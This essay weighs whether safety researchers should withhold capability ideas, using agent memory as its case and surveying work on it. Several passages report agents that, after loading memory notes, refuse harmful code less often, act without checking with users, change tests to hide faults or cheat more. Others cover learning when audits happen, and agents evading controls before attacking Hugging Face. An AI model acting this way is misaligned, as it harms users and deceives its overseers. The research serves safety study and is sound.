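Christiano considered AI systems that do research and thought their effects cancelled out. They make lost time harder to win back later (lower *r*), but they can also work on safety, which makes each later day more valuable (higher *v*). If *r* halves to 0.25 and *v* doubles to 4, the net effect is still zero. The effects cancel only if AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research. That is far from certain, because capabilities are easier to measure and so easier to train for. If *v* rises only to 3, each day of acceleration loses a quarter of a day.

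The valuable late period may also be hard to use. A participant in the discussion of *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* suspects that AI will become dangerous before it speeds up research much. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that a pause will be harder to achieve later than now. Competition is part of the difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, although no company can slow down alone without losing ground. *Slowing AI* adds that a leading company can use up its lead only once, so a lead used for caution now won't be available later.

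On the other side, there is some evidence that concrete failures produce more safety work. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks and strengthened its research environments. People could hardly have made those repairs in 2023.

But this also suggests that some of the valuable days have already arrived. In the statement TheZvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If a day now is worth as much as a day later, *v* is 1, and with *r* at 0.5 each day of acceleration loses half a day. With the same *r*, the formula made faster agents look harmless in 2023, but it gives a worse result in late 2026.

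### Relative speed

Differential development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the idea to Bostrom and states the principle as changing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. He imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before long sea voyages and so prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

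Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away and adequate safety methods are 66 months away, leaving a gap of six months. A publication brings the dangerous AI forward by two months. If it also brings the safety methods forward by five, the gap shrinks to three months, and the publication has helped even though dangerous AI arrives sooner. If it brings the safety methods forward by only one month, the gap grows to seven.

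Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technology to suppressing dangerous technology, because suppression has a mixed record. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or one authority can decide. They tend to fail when many parties have strong incentives to develop it and can do so cheaply and out of sight. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, which made controls feasible even after the general secrets were known. A method for agent memory is much more like strong encryption, whose spread the US government tried and largely failed to limit in the 1990s because code is easy to copy.

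The same reasoning applies to different routes to AGI. One commenter on Christiano's post said that if agents built on language models are clearly the easiest route, companies will take it without anyone's help. Publishing improvements to these agents makes sense as a safety measure only if a more dangerous route is about as easy, because only then could the improvements change which route companies choose.

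### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how competition affects caution, leaving out calendar time. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

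A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Here µ is the highest capability a team can have, *e* is the level of enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a leader tends to be less cautious when its rival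 is close.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What teams know | µ = 2, *e* = 1 | µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Their own only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. Public knowledge is the most dangerous in the first column, but it is safer than private knowledge in the second, where enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the 0% in the first column to 60%.

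The model is very simple. It has one race, one winner and no government intervention. Teams can't learn from accidents or agree to slow down, although the authors discuss agreements and mergers as ways to reduce the danger. They also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that such agreements need. Companies in 2026 publish test results and sell their models, so complete ignorance of capabilities is no longer possible.

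The model covers information about how capable each team is, not how to build anything, so it applies most directly to announcing results. The effect of publishing a method depends on which teams lacked it. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the leader is at 1.5 with its rival at 1.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If a new memory method raises both teams by 0.2, the lead and the safety level stay the same. If the leader already had the method and only the rival gains from it, the lead falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

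## Would others find the idea soon anyway?

The third premise is that others would take a long time to find the idea on their own. The length of that delay limits both the harm of publishing and the benefit of withholding. If companies would find an idea within two months anyway, publishing it speeds them up by at most two months.

How soon others find the idea depends on how hard it is to find and how many people are looking. As a rough model, suppose ten teams are working separately. Each would take five years on average to find the idea and, until it does, is equally likely to succeed in any month. The average wait until one of them finds it is 60/10, or six months. With thirty teams, it falls to two months. Others can therefore soon find even a fairly difficult idea if it is in a fashionable area.

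The team that finds the idea may keep it secret too. With ten teams, the second discovery comes on average almost seven months after the first (60/9), and the slowest team takes more than fourteen years. The six-month wait for the first discovery is what matters to someone worried about whichever company builds dangerous AI first, but the longer waits matter as well if the worry is how many companies will be able to build it.

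Herd expected others to find his ideas soon. Agent memory is a reasonable test of that prediction, because companies and universities have published a great deal about it in the two years since.

### Published memory systems since Herd's comment

A public plan for work on episodic memory appeared within about two months. In February 2025 Pink and colleagues sorted existing methods into families and showed in a table which of their five properties each family lacked, so anyone could see where work was needed. Methods that stretch the context window, for example, had every property except lasting storage. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights, provided lasting storage but could not learn from a single exposure.

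Much of the thinking behind Herd's idea is thirty years old. In 1995 three researchers proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain has a fast system that stores individual events and a slow one that gradually extracts general patterns from them. Herd had said that someone could work out his idea again without a doctorate in computational neuroscience, but people who knew this literature were working in AI anyway. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a start-up, Engram, whose team draws on computational neuroscience and wants to train a customer's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

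Google published a much simpler design in September 2025. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges after each task whether the agent succeeded, without access to the right answer. The model then writes a few short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. The program later retrieves these lessons by similarity, as simpler systems retrieve episodes. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time without memory and 48.8% with it. With memory, it also needed fewer steps, 8.3 on average instead of 9.7. The code is public.

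Anthropic released a memory tool for developers at about the same time. It lets Claude create, read and edit files in a folder that persists between conversations. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the tool, together with a feature that clears old material from the context window, improved performance on an internal search test by 39%, compared with 29% for clearing alone. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool raised performance about 8% above the level reached with clearing alone (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gave no absolute scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the agent performed without either feature.

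In November 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) described a different approach, developed at Google, that stores memories in the model's weights. Google's experimental model, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different speeds. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it. The full paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), explains how training can then pass the knowledge back to the fast block. Google reported that Hope beat standard models on several tests.

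People disagree about how new this was. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says "The idea was already around" and that Hope probably just forgets a little less. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought the model, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, was still far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks. Google released no official code or weights, but an outsider has since rebuilt a small version from the paper. According to *HOPE*, the page describing that version, the recipe takes about seven hours on one graphics processor or the equivalent. The rebuild shows that the paper's description was good enough to copy, but with only 30.6 million parameters, it is little evidence of whether the method would work in a large model.

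By 2026 memory had become an ordinary product feature. That May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its stored notes. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its completion rates rose about sixfold in tests. The agents must therefore have been finishing at most about 17% of those tasks without it, which suggests that something specific was blocking them. Harvey's examples of what the agents remembered include workarounds for particular file types.

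Other groups kept arriving at similar combinations. In June, *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined stores for facts, past episodes and procedures, and used a separate critic agent to help decide what to keep. The team included researchers at Princeton, Amazon and Arm.

The most informative account comes from IBM, because its engineers measured their system on several models and then shipped it. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), the model that runs the agent also writes one to three lessons from each past run. The system merges near-duplicates into guidelines, counts how many lessons support each one, and gives the agent either all the guidelines or a selection. The main test was AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email and payments. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of tasks with all 191 of its guidelines, up from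 79.8%. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all of its guidelines and to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones, although the team chose the best-scoring setting based on the test results.

IBM also ran a rival method, Agentic Context Engineering, on the same tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, IBM's system scored 89.3% and the rival scored 80.4%, but the team noticed that the rival's agent had started from a lower score, 72.0%, because it used different instructions. IBM's method raised its agent's score by 9.5 points and the rival raised its agent's by 8.4, a difference of about two tasks out of 168, which is well within the noise. IBM's method was cheaper to run, because the rival used more than twice as much text per task. But if IBM had kept its method secret, a competitor could have got nearly the same improvement in accuracy from work that was already public.

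### Memories that made agents worse

Some of these systems make the model perform worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from the puzzles, revising the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

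The experience was therefore useful until repeated rewriting spoiled it. Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from dissimilar tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and wrote rules that fitted only the cases they had seen. They also gave agents built on four newer models full control over their own memories. All four improved at first, then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, collects several other studies in which memory stopped helping, and concludes that an ungoverned memory can be worse than none.

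IBM found that many of its agent's runs had produced the same wrong guideline, which was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after seeing five items on the first page. The guideline had a lot of support because so many runs had suggested it. An engineer fixed it by hand.

One remedy is to keep the original records. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) link every lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The agent can look these up when a lesson seems incomplete, conflicts with another or came from a failure. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score rose from 79.5% without memory to 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. Lee and colleagues also retested ReasoningBank with a newer model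 and a memory that stayed fixed during the test. ReasoningBank averaged 81.7% but did worse than no memory on four of the eight sets.

| Source | Test | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
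| Jayaram and colleagues | AppWorld | GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Eight sets of tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 19 solved puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 100% | about 54% |

The advice to keep detailed records is a small, practical idea that was itself rediscovered, apparently within months. Zhang and colleagues recommended it in May 2026. IBM's engineers reached it after first asking a model for a short list of the most relevant rules. The twelve rules they got read well but raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points. Most of the value lay in lessons that had come up only once, so the team made keeping everything the default. Their November paper doesn't cite Zhang and colleagues, though it does mention an earlier warning in the Agentic Context Engineering work about losing detail in summaries.

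### Whether anyone has found Herd's idea

Herd was right that memory would be fairly easy to improve. Several unrelated groups did it using short written notes, without changing the model. We can't tell from the record whether any of them found what he was withholding, because he hasn't said what it was. It may be in one of the papers above or in a company's private code, or nobody else may have thought of it yet.

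The size of the gains is ambiguous evidence about whether others have found Herd's idea. He hoped for agents that decide what to learn and teach themselves new work, and an improvement of five or ten points on a benchmark falls well short of that. His idea may be much better than the published ones and still undiscovered, or it may be one of them and he expected too much of it. He had also given himself five years, and only two have passed.

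The published record is skewed as well. Companies have little reason to describe their best systems, and researchers rarely publish results on memory systems that didn't help. IBM's paper is an exception to both patterns. Its first trial in a multi-agent assistant showed no significant benefit, and the engineers later discovered that a bug had stopped the memory from storing anything new.

One commenter had warned Herd about this kind of delay in the original thread. He argued that improving memory is much easier than making it practically useful, and that getting from a prototype to something robust can take years or decades, as with driverless cars. Herd replied that people he knew were already finding memory useful in chatbots, and that their main problem was that searches slowed as the store grew. IBM's experience supports both of them. The system works and customers can use it, but three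 operational failures took more calendar time than any research question. Reading Herd's idea would not have prevented those failures, which included an error message that the test program hid.

### The several discoveries of chain-of-thought prompting

For most withheld ideas, nobody can check how long others took to find them, but the history of chain-of-thought prompting is public. The technique gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the model, found that it did better at arithmetic if a character explained each step. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described similar prompts in a paper in February 2021. That November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues reported training models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad".

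Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the technique "chain-of-thought prompting" in January 2022. They showed that a few worked examples raised the score of PaLM, a large Google model, from 18% to 57% on a set of school maths problems. A few months later, another group got much of the benefit just by adding the words "Let's think step by step".

Some of these people may have heard about the earlier finds, so it is uncertain how many of the discoveries were independent. Even so, the first of these papers came only about seven months after the players found the trick, and the players were hobbyists with no access to the model's weights. A safety researcher who had noticed the trick in July 2020 and kept quiet would probably have delayed it very little.

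Using chain of thought well took much longer. OpenAI announced o1 more than two and a half years after Wei's paper. The basic idea was public during that time, but companies lacked a good way to train models to use it. Withholding the prompt might have had no effect on when o1 appeared.

### Leaders, followers and people who change jobs

The lag between leading and following models, such as the four months between o1 and R1, gives another rough guide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

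These estimates measure gaps in performance, which can be longer or shorter than the time it takes to rediscover an idea. A developer that is behind may already know the method but lack the chips to use it. It may also reach the same score with a different method, or by training on the leader's outputs, and never find the original idea. The estimates also cover whole models, which combine many ideas, and nobody has a comparable figure for single methods.

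People carry ideas between companies too. Wei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2023, contributed to o1, and left for Meta in 2025. California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing employees from taking documents, but they still remember which experiments failed.

A researcher outside the companies who tells nobody her idea has no colleagues who could take it to another employer, so job changes don't speed up the first rediscovery. They do spread the idea once a team has rediscovered it. In the model with ten teams, the slowest team takes more than fourteen years because it has to find the idea alone. If a few people who know the idea change jobs every year, most of the ten teams will have it long before then, even if nobody publishes it.

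### When AI does the searching

AI that helps with research should shorten the lag before others find the idea. If every team can test ideas five times as fast, a lag of six months becomes about five weeks. Whether withholding the idea is then less useful depends on who needs the time. A government trying to pass a law would have five weeks instead of six months, but safety researchers who also work five times as fast would get as much done in that time as they once did in six months.

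Training can also make a clever design less necessary. One forum writer published a scheme in which a model finishes a task and writes notes, and fresh copies of the model then attempt other tasks using those notes. The reward depends on how well the copies do, with a penalty for long notes. A model trained this way could learn what to write down without an engineer having to work it out. The writer hadn't tested the scheme or searched the literature thoroughly, and said others had already discussed the general approach.

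*Memorilla* (October 2026) provides some evidence for training. It describes a memory attached to a small language model whose own weights stayed fixed. The memory was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek had published more than two years earlier. On text adventure games, the model without the memory averaged 0.186 when it read the full history of the game. Adding the untrained memory lowered the score to 0.153, and training the memory raised it to 0.242.

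Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that AI can already find good memory designs by itself. The four newer models they tested could revise or delete their memories freely, and all four ended below their peak performance. But these models were managing notes while doing other work. An AI system assigned to memory research could run controlled comparisons and would probably notice that its notes were doing harm. METR's finding that AI had probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that companies already benefit a lot from such work.

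### Ideas that nobody picks up

Competent teams do overlook useful ideas. In 2020, researchers at Meta introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up text in an external database. According to Transformer, it interested mostly academics at first because companies were busy making their models bigger. It is now widely used. Jayaram and colleagues trace dreaming, the practice of consolidating experience offline, to the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, thirty-one years before Anthropic's dreaming product.

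These cases can support either side. The ideas were public the whole time, and publishing them didn't cause a rush to use them. They may have needed better models, since IBM found that one of the weaker models it tested, Gemma-4-31B, gained almost nothing from its own lessons. On the other hand, if companies can ignore a published idea for years, they might also fail for years to think of an unpublished one. Parts of agent memory are still neglected, by some accounts. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), which built an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, criticizes researchers for concentrating on retrieving existing knowledge instead of building agents that learn from experience.

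A few ideas that others are slow to find can dominate the average lag. If others would find nine out of ten withheld ideas in two months and the tenth only after five years, the average lag is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 months, and the tenth idea accounts for six of those months. If that idea is also ten times as useful as each of the others, it accounts for about 97% of the total delay weighted by usefulness. A researcher whose past ideas were all soon found by others could therefore still be right to worry about the next one.

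The most useful ideas may not be the ones others would take longest to find, though. A problem that everyone considers important attracts more people, which shortens the time until someone else solves it. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks continual learning may need only three to five more big papers, and many well-funded teams would like to write them. Others will probably take longer to find an idea whose importance they can't yet see, but its discoverer may have trouble seeing its importance too.

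### Whether safety researchers have ideas that companies lack

All of this assumes that the researcher has something new. When one forum writer urged alignment researchers to publish less, several colleagues replied that these researchers were overestimating themselves. They said that it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much, and that companies aren't mainly short of ideas.

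One researcher guessed that more than ten times as many people work on building AGI or improving capabilities as on safety. If both groups are equally good at capabilities work, moving every safety researcher to it full-time would speed it up by less than 10%. The accidental side effects of their safety work should speed it up far less. Publication would be dangerous only if safety researchers were much better at advancing capabilities than people who do it for a living.

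The writer who had urged caution answered that their ideas need only be reasonably good. Another participant objected that such arithmetic leaves out what we know about particular ideas. The usual counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it helped OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a popular product. The commenter who gave the numbers doubted that example. He thought people concerned about safety may well have sped up AI a good deal, but mostly by working on capabilities directly.

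Averages tell us little about someone like Herd, who came to the subject after two decades in another field. An outsider with unusual training could plausibly have an idea that engineers have missed. But Pink and colleagues applied much of the same science to the same problem within about two months of his comment, so his background was less rare than it may have seemed to readers of an alignment forum.

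Outsiders also can't see what companies already know. One alignment researcher observed that the frontier is so far ahead, and so much of it secret, that people who don't follow it closely naturally think their insights are newer than they are. If they are also too worried to investigate an idea, they may go on believing it is better than it is. Small experiments would often show how good the idea is, but he also pointed out that anyone who deliberately tests whether an idea improves capabilities is already doing capabilities research.

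## What alignment research loses when details are kept back

The fourth premise is that withholding details helps safety more than it hurts alignment research. Herd had described one way it hurts research in April 2023, twenty months before his comment on episodic memory. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he wrote that he and probably many others had limited their discussion of language model agents because they considered it an infohazard. By then programmers were building such agents in the open, and Herd wrote that "the infohazard cat is pretty much out of that bag." He found that because he hadn't discussed agents, he had failed to think through how they might affect AI progress and alignment.

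The post gives some idea of what he had been missing. He suggests that developers put an agent's safety-related goals back into its context window often enough to keep guiding it, and that they leave out functions that would refine its self-awareness. Neither suggestion would help anyone much in building a more capable agent. He had earlier kept silent about the whole subject, though most of it was harmless to discuss.

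A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* said that some alignment researchers had known agents were coming, but that the first ones surprised many others. The commenter worried that infohazard policies were keeping safety researchers uninformed while capabilities researchers talked freely, but still favoured leaving the policies as they were for the time being.

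### What private sharing preserves

Two alignment researchers, discussing whether to publish research into the inner workings of neural networks, listed five benefits of publishing:

1. Collaboration. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people combining different approaches, which is much easier if they can read each other's work.
2. Access. Newcomers and people without connections can build on the work.
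3. Legitimacy. Publications help researchers get jobs and organisations get grants.
4. Growth. People elsewhere notice that the field exists, and some of them join it.
5. Correction. Authors who expect strangers to read their work check it more carefully, and readers find the mistakes that remain.

Private sharing still lets a few trusted colleagues work together, and the two researchers thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a fairly small community. Colleagues can also find errors, although they often share the author's assumptions. The only legitimacy the work earns is a good reputation among those who have seen it, and newcomers get almost nothing.

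One commenter on their post thought people overestimate how much publishing adds beyond sharing within a single research group. When someone asked how such sharing could work outside one organisation, the commenter had no better idea, especially for people working independently.

Research on agent memory shows what outsiders can contribute. In January 2025, Chad DeChant of Columbia University in New York gave mostly theoretical reasons to worry in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. That September, Shao, Ren and colleagues, most of them in Shanghai, cited the paper in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and supplied experiments. If DeChant had sent the argument only to trusted colleagues, it might never have reached the second team.

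Researchers tested a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past work. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with its strategies loaded into the context window, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that another remedy, storing examples of refusals, made agents the most resistant to harmful requests, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks.

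### How new memories could change an agent's behaviour

Herd returned to memory in 2025 with *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, which argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its values, even if nobody changes the values. Similarly, a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people may start applying that training very differently if it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion.

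Developers can't easily block this kind of learning, because the same ability that lets an agent remember which folder its reports go in would let it remember how to hide its actions. Herd doubted that anyone could neatly separate the useful learning from the harmful. He proposed testing the problem right away by giving an agent an existing, limited memory system and placing it in a text-based virtual world. Researchers could see whether the agent's beliefs shifted even if it wasn't good at anything.

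He also expected memory systems to improve quickly, but he didn't explain why, because the speed wasn't central to his argument. Readers lose very little from the omission, since the warning depends on agents having memory and hardly at all on how they get it.

DeChant reached related conclusions by starting from human memory. An agent that remembered what it had done and what it had told people could keep up a complicated deception. It could learn when safety audits take place, or what they look like, and behave well during them. It might retain private information that its user wanted it to forget. Nobody could predict which memories it would collect or how it would use them. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when asked to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.

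DeChant proposed four principles for safer memory:

- People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- The memories should be in a form that users can detach from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

With memory of this kind, people could check what an agent had done while nobody was watching. They could also withhold the agent's own history from it, which is easier than withholding information that is on the internet. Companies haven't followed all four principles. For instance, Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude edit its own notes.

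DeChant wanted safety researchers to compare the possible designs early, so that developers could choose the safer ones. This is a more direct argument for disclosing technical detail than anything in Herd's post, because researchers can't compare designs without knowing what they are.

### Testing agents that remember

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experiences could make an agent dangerous. They gave each model 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user told it not to bother, in one of six wordings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Each model produced up to 120 notes.

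The researchers then started a new session, loaded a note and gave the agent a simulated task with much higher stakes. In 200 of these scenarios, the details included a reason to check with the user before going ahead. In one, the agent had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with a note from an earlier deletion.

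Half of the 200 scenarios concerned everyday matters such as housing and education, far from the coding chores that had produced the notes. The agents acted without checking in these shares of the everyday runs:

| Model | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
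| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 3% | 5% |

The notes usually did more damage than the transcripts because they dropped the context. An AI grader rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. But the notes that looked narrow had an unsafe-action rate of 79%, almost as high as the 86% for the broadest ones. This is a problem for DeChant's first principle, because people could read every note, but reading them was a poor way to tell which were dangerous.

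A second test involved software repairs. The agents first did ten jobs in which the code was right and its test was out of date, so the proper repair was to change the test. Then they worked on safeguards in which the code was wrong and the test correctly failed, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user administrator's rights. In 3% of runs without memory, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 82% of runs with its own notes and in under 1% with full transcripts.

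Liang and colleagues designed these situations to bring out the failure, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also loaded each memory automatically, whereas a working agent usually has to retrieve the right one from a large store. Fable 5 did much better than the older models on both tests, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But on a separate coding benchmark, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but raised the older Sonnet 4.6's by only four percentage points.

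Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked what happens as an agent's memory fills up. Counting an agent's mistakes over time doesn't answer this, because its tasks may also be getting harder. Using a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, they showed that violations accumulated as the emails became more sensitive, whether or not the agent had a memory.

The researchers therefore kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. In one simulation, an assistant at a medical practice worked through about 4,000 messages and requests concerning 13 overlapping patient stories. After every 200 of these, the researchers froze its memory and gave it the same 40 test requests, without letting it store anything from them. They also ran each test request with no memory. They counted a violation against the memory only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer,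 the agent without it gave a safe one, and the unsafe part could have come from something in the memory. For example, the assistant might put one diabetic patient's details into a reply to another diabetic patient.

The researchers compared eight published memory designs. In simulations, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% as their stores grew, while a design that kept only recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. Designs that retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text, because a summary can merge details from separate cases. The researchers had picked test requests that caused at least one design to fail in a trial run, which inflates the rates. Rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose as the stores grew.

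The study also produced a possible defence. The agent has to retrieve the harmful material before it can misuse it, so a monitor can inspect the retrieved material before the agent answers. The study's monitor caught 97% of the violations in the medical simulation, but it also raised many false alarms.

### Which of this work needed the details

None of this research needed an unpublished method. Herd and DeChant needed only the general idea of memory. Liang and colleagues used models that anyone can pay to use, with Anthropic's public memory tool for the Claude models. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 existing models. The median failure rate was 53% on tests of whether memories leak into unrelated subjects, and above 90% on tests of whether memories lead models to tell users what they want to hear.

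Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also worked with existing models in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or care with money, and found that these facts changed the settings agents chose for unrelated tasks. Agents chose worse settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored facts were neutral.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues did need technical detail, as did Shao and colleagues. They ran particular memory methods, which they could do because the inventors had published them. If every inventor had kept their ideas back as Herd did, the eight designs would not have been available to compare. One researcher keeping back one idea does far less harm to safety research than a general habit of secrecy would.

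This record is also biased in favour of withholding, because a study that needed Herd's method could not appear in it. In such a study, someone would probably build an agent with the new method, run it through the same fixed requests as its memory grew, and publish the results before a company released anything similar. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found large differences between designs, so results from old designs may not hold for a new one. Their findings are a reason to worry about Herd's idea if it makes agents search their past more widely, but there may be less reason if it keeps more of the original record.

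A safety researcher could learn something from much less than the full method. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why it matters whether a system learns by storing text or by changing its weights. Someone can delete harmful text, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Changing weights also undermines safety testing, because users later get a different version of the model from the one evaluators tested. For example, a model might learn from its users that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuse less. Herd could have said which kind of learning he had in mind without revealing the mechanism, although even that would have hinted at where to look.

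The time available for safety work depends on who hears about a new capability idea. Suppose a researcher has an idea that a company would find on its own in six months and then take two more months to build into a product. If she publishes today, safety researchers have two months before the product comes out. If she tells only five colleagues, they have eight months, or 40 researcher-months. Publishing matches that only if it attracts at least 20 people, and the product then comes out six months earlier. If she tells nobody, other researchers start when the product comes out.

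Private sharing does rather well on these numbers, but they are based on the assumptions that five colleagues are as useful as any other five people and that nobody leaks the details. The five would also have trouble publishing their findings. They could report that a new kind of memory was dangerous, but they couldn't explain how to make it safer without describing the memory itself.

### Telling people what AI can do

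Christiano's case for openness is mostly that evaluators should publish their tests, their results, and descriptions of what AI systems do well and badly. He would also have let them reveal small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. His argument therefore supports publishing Herd's forecast much more than publishing Herd's method.

He gave several reasons to think this knowledge reduces risk. Companies that underestimate their own models take too few precautions. How much a company should spend on security, for instance, depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, or can't find a way around its controls. OpenAI's agents found a way around theirs before they attacked Hugging Face. Governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and reckless policies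 are harder to defend when everyone can see what the systems do.

Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing this information at 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it causes. He thought the harm was small partly because the people pushing AI forward already know its abilities well, so publication mostly informs everyone else. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained staff, which extra excitement can't increase very quickly.

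His low estimate of the loss also depends on his view that some of the time lost now is regained later, when it is worth more. That view looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2023. The loss would have to be five times his estimate to equal the benefit at the lower end of his range, which leaves a lot of room for error. But the ratio isn't based on data, and someone who started with a different guess would have no reason to adopt his.

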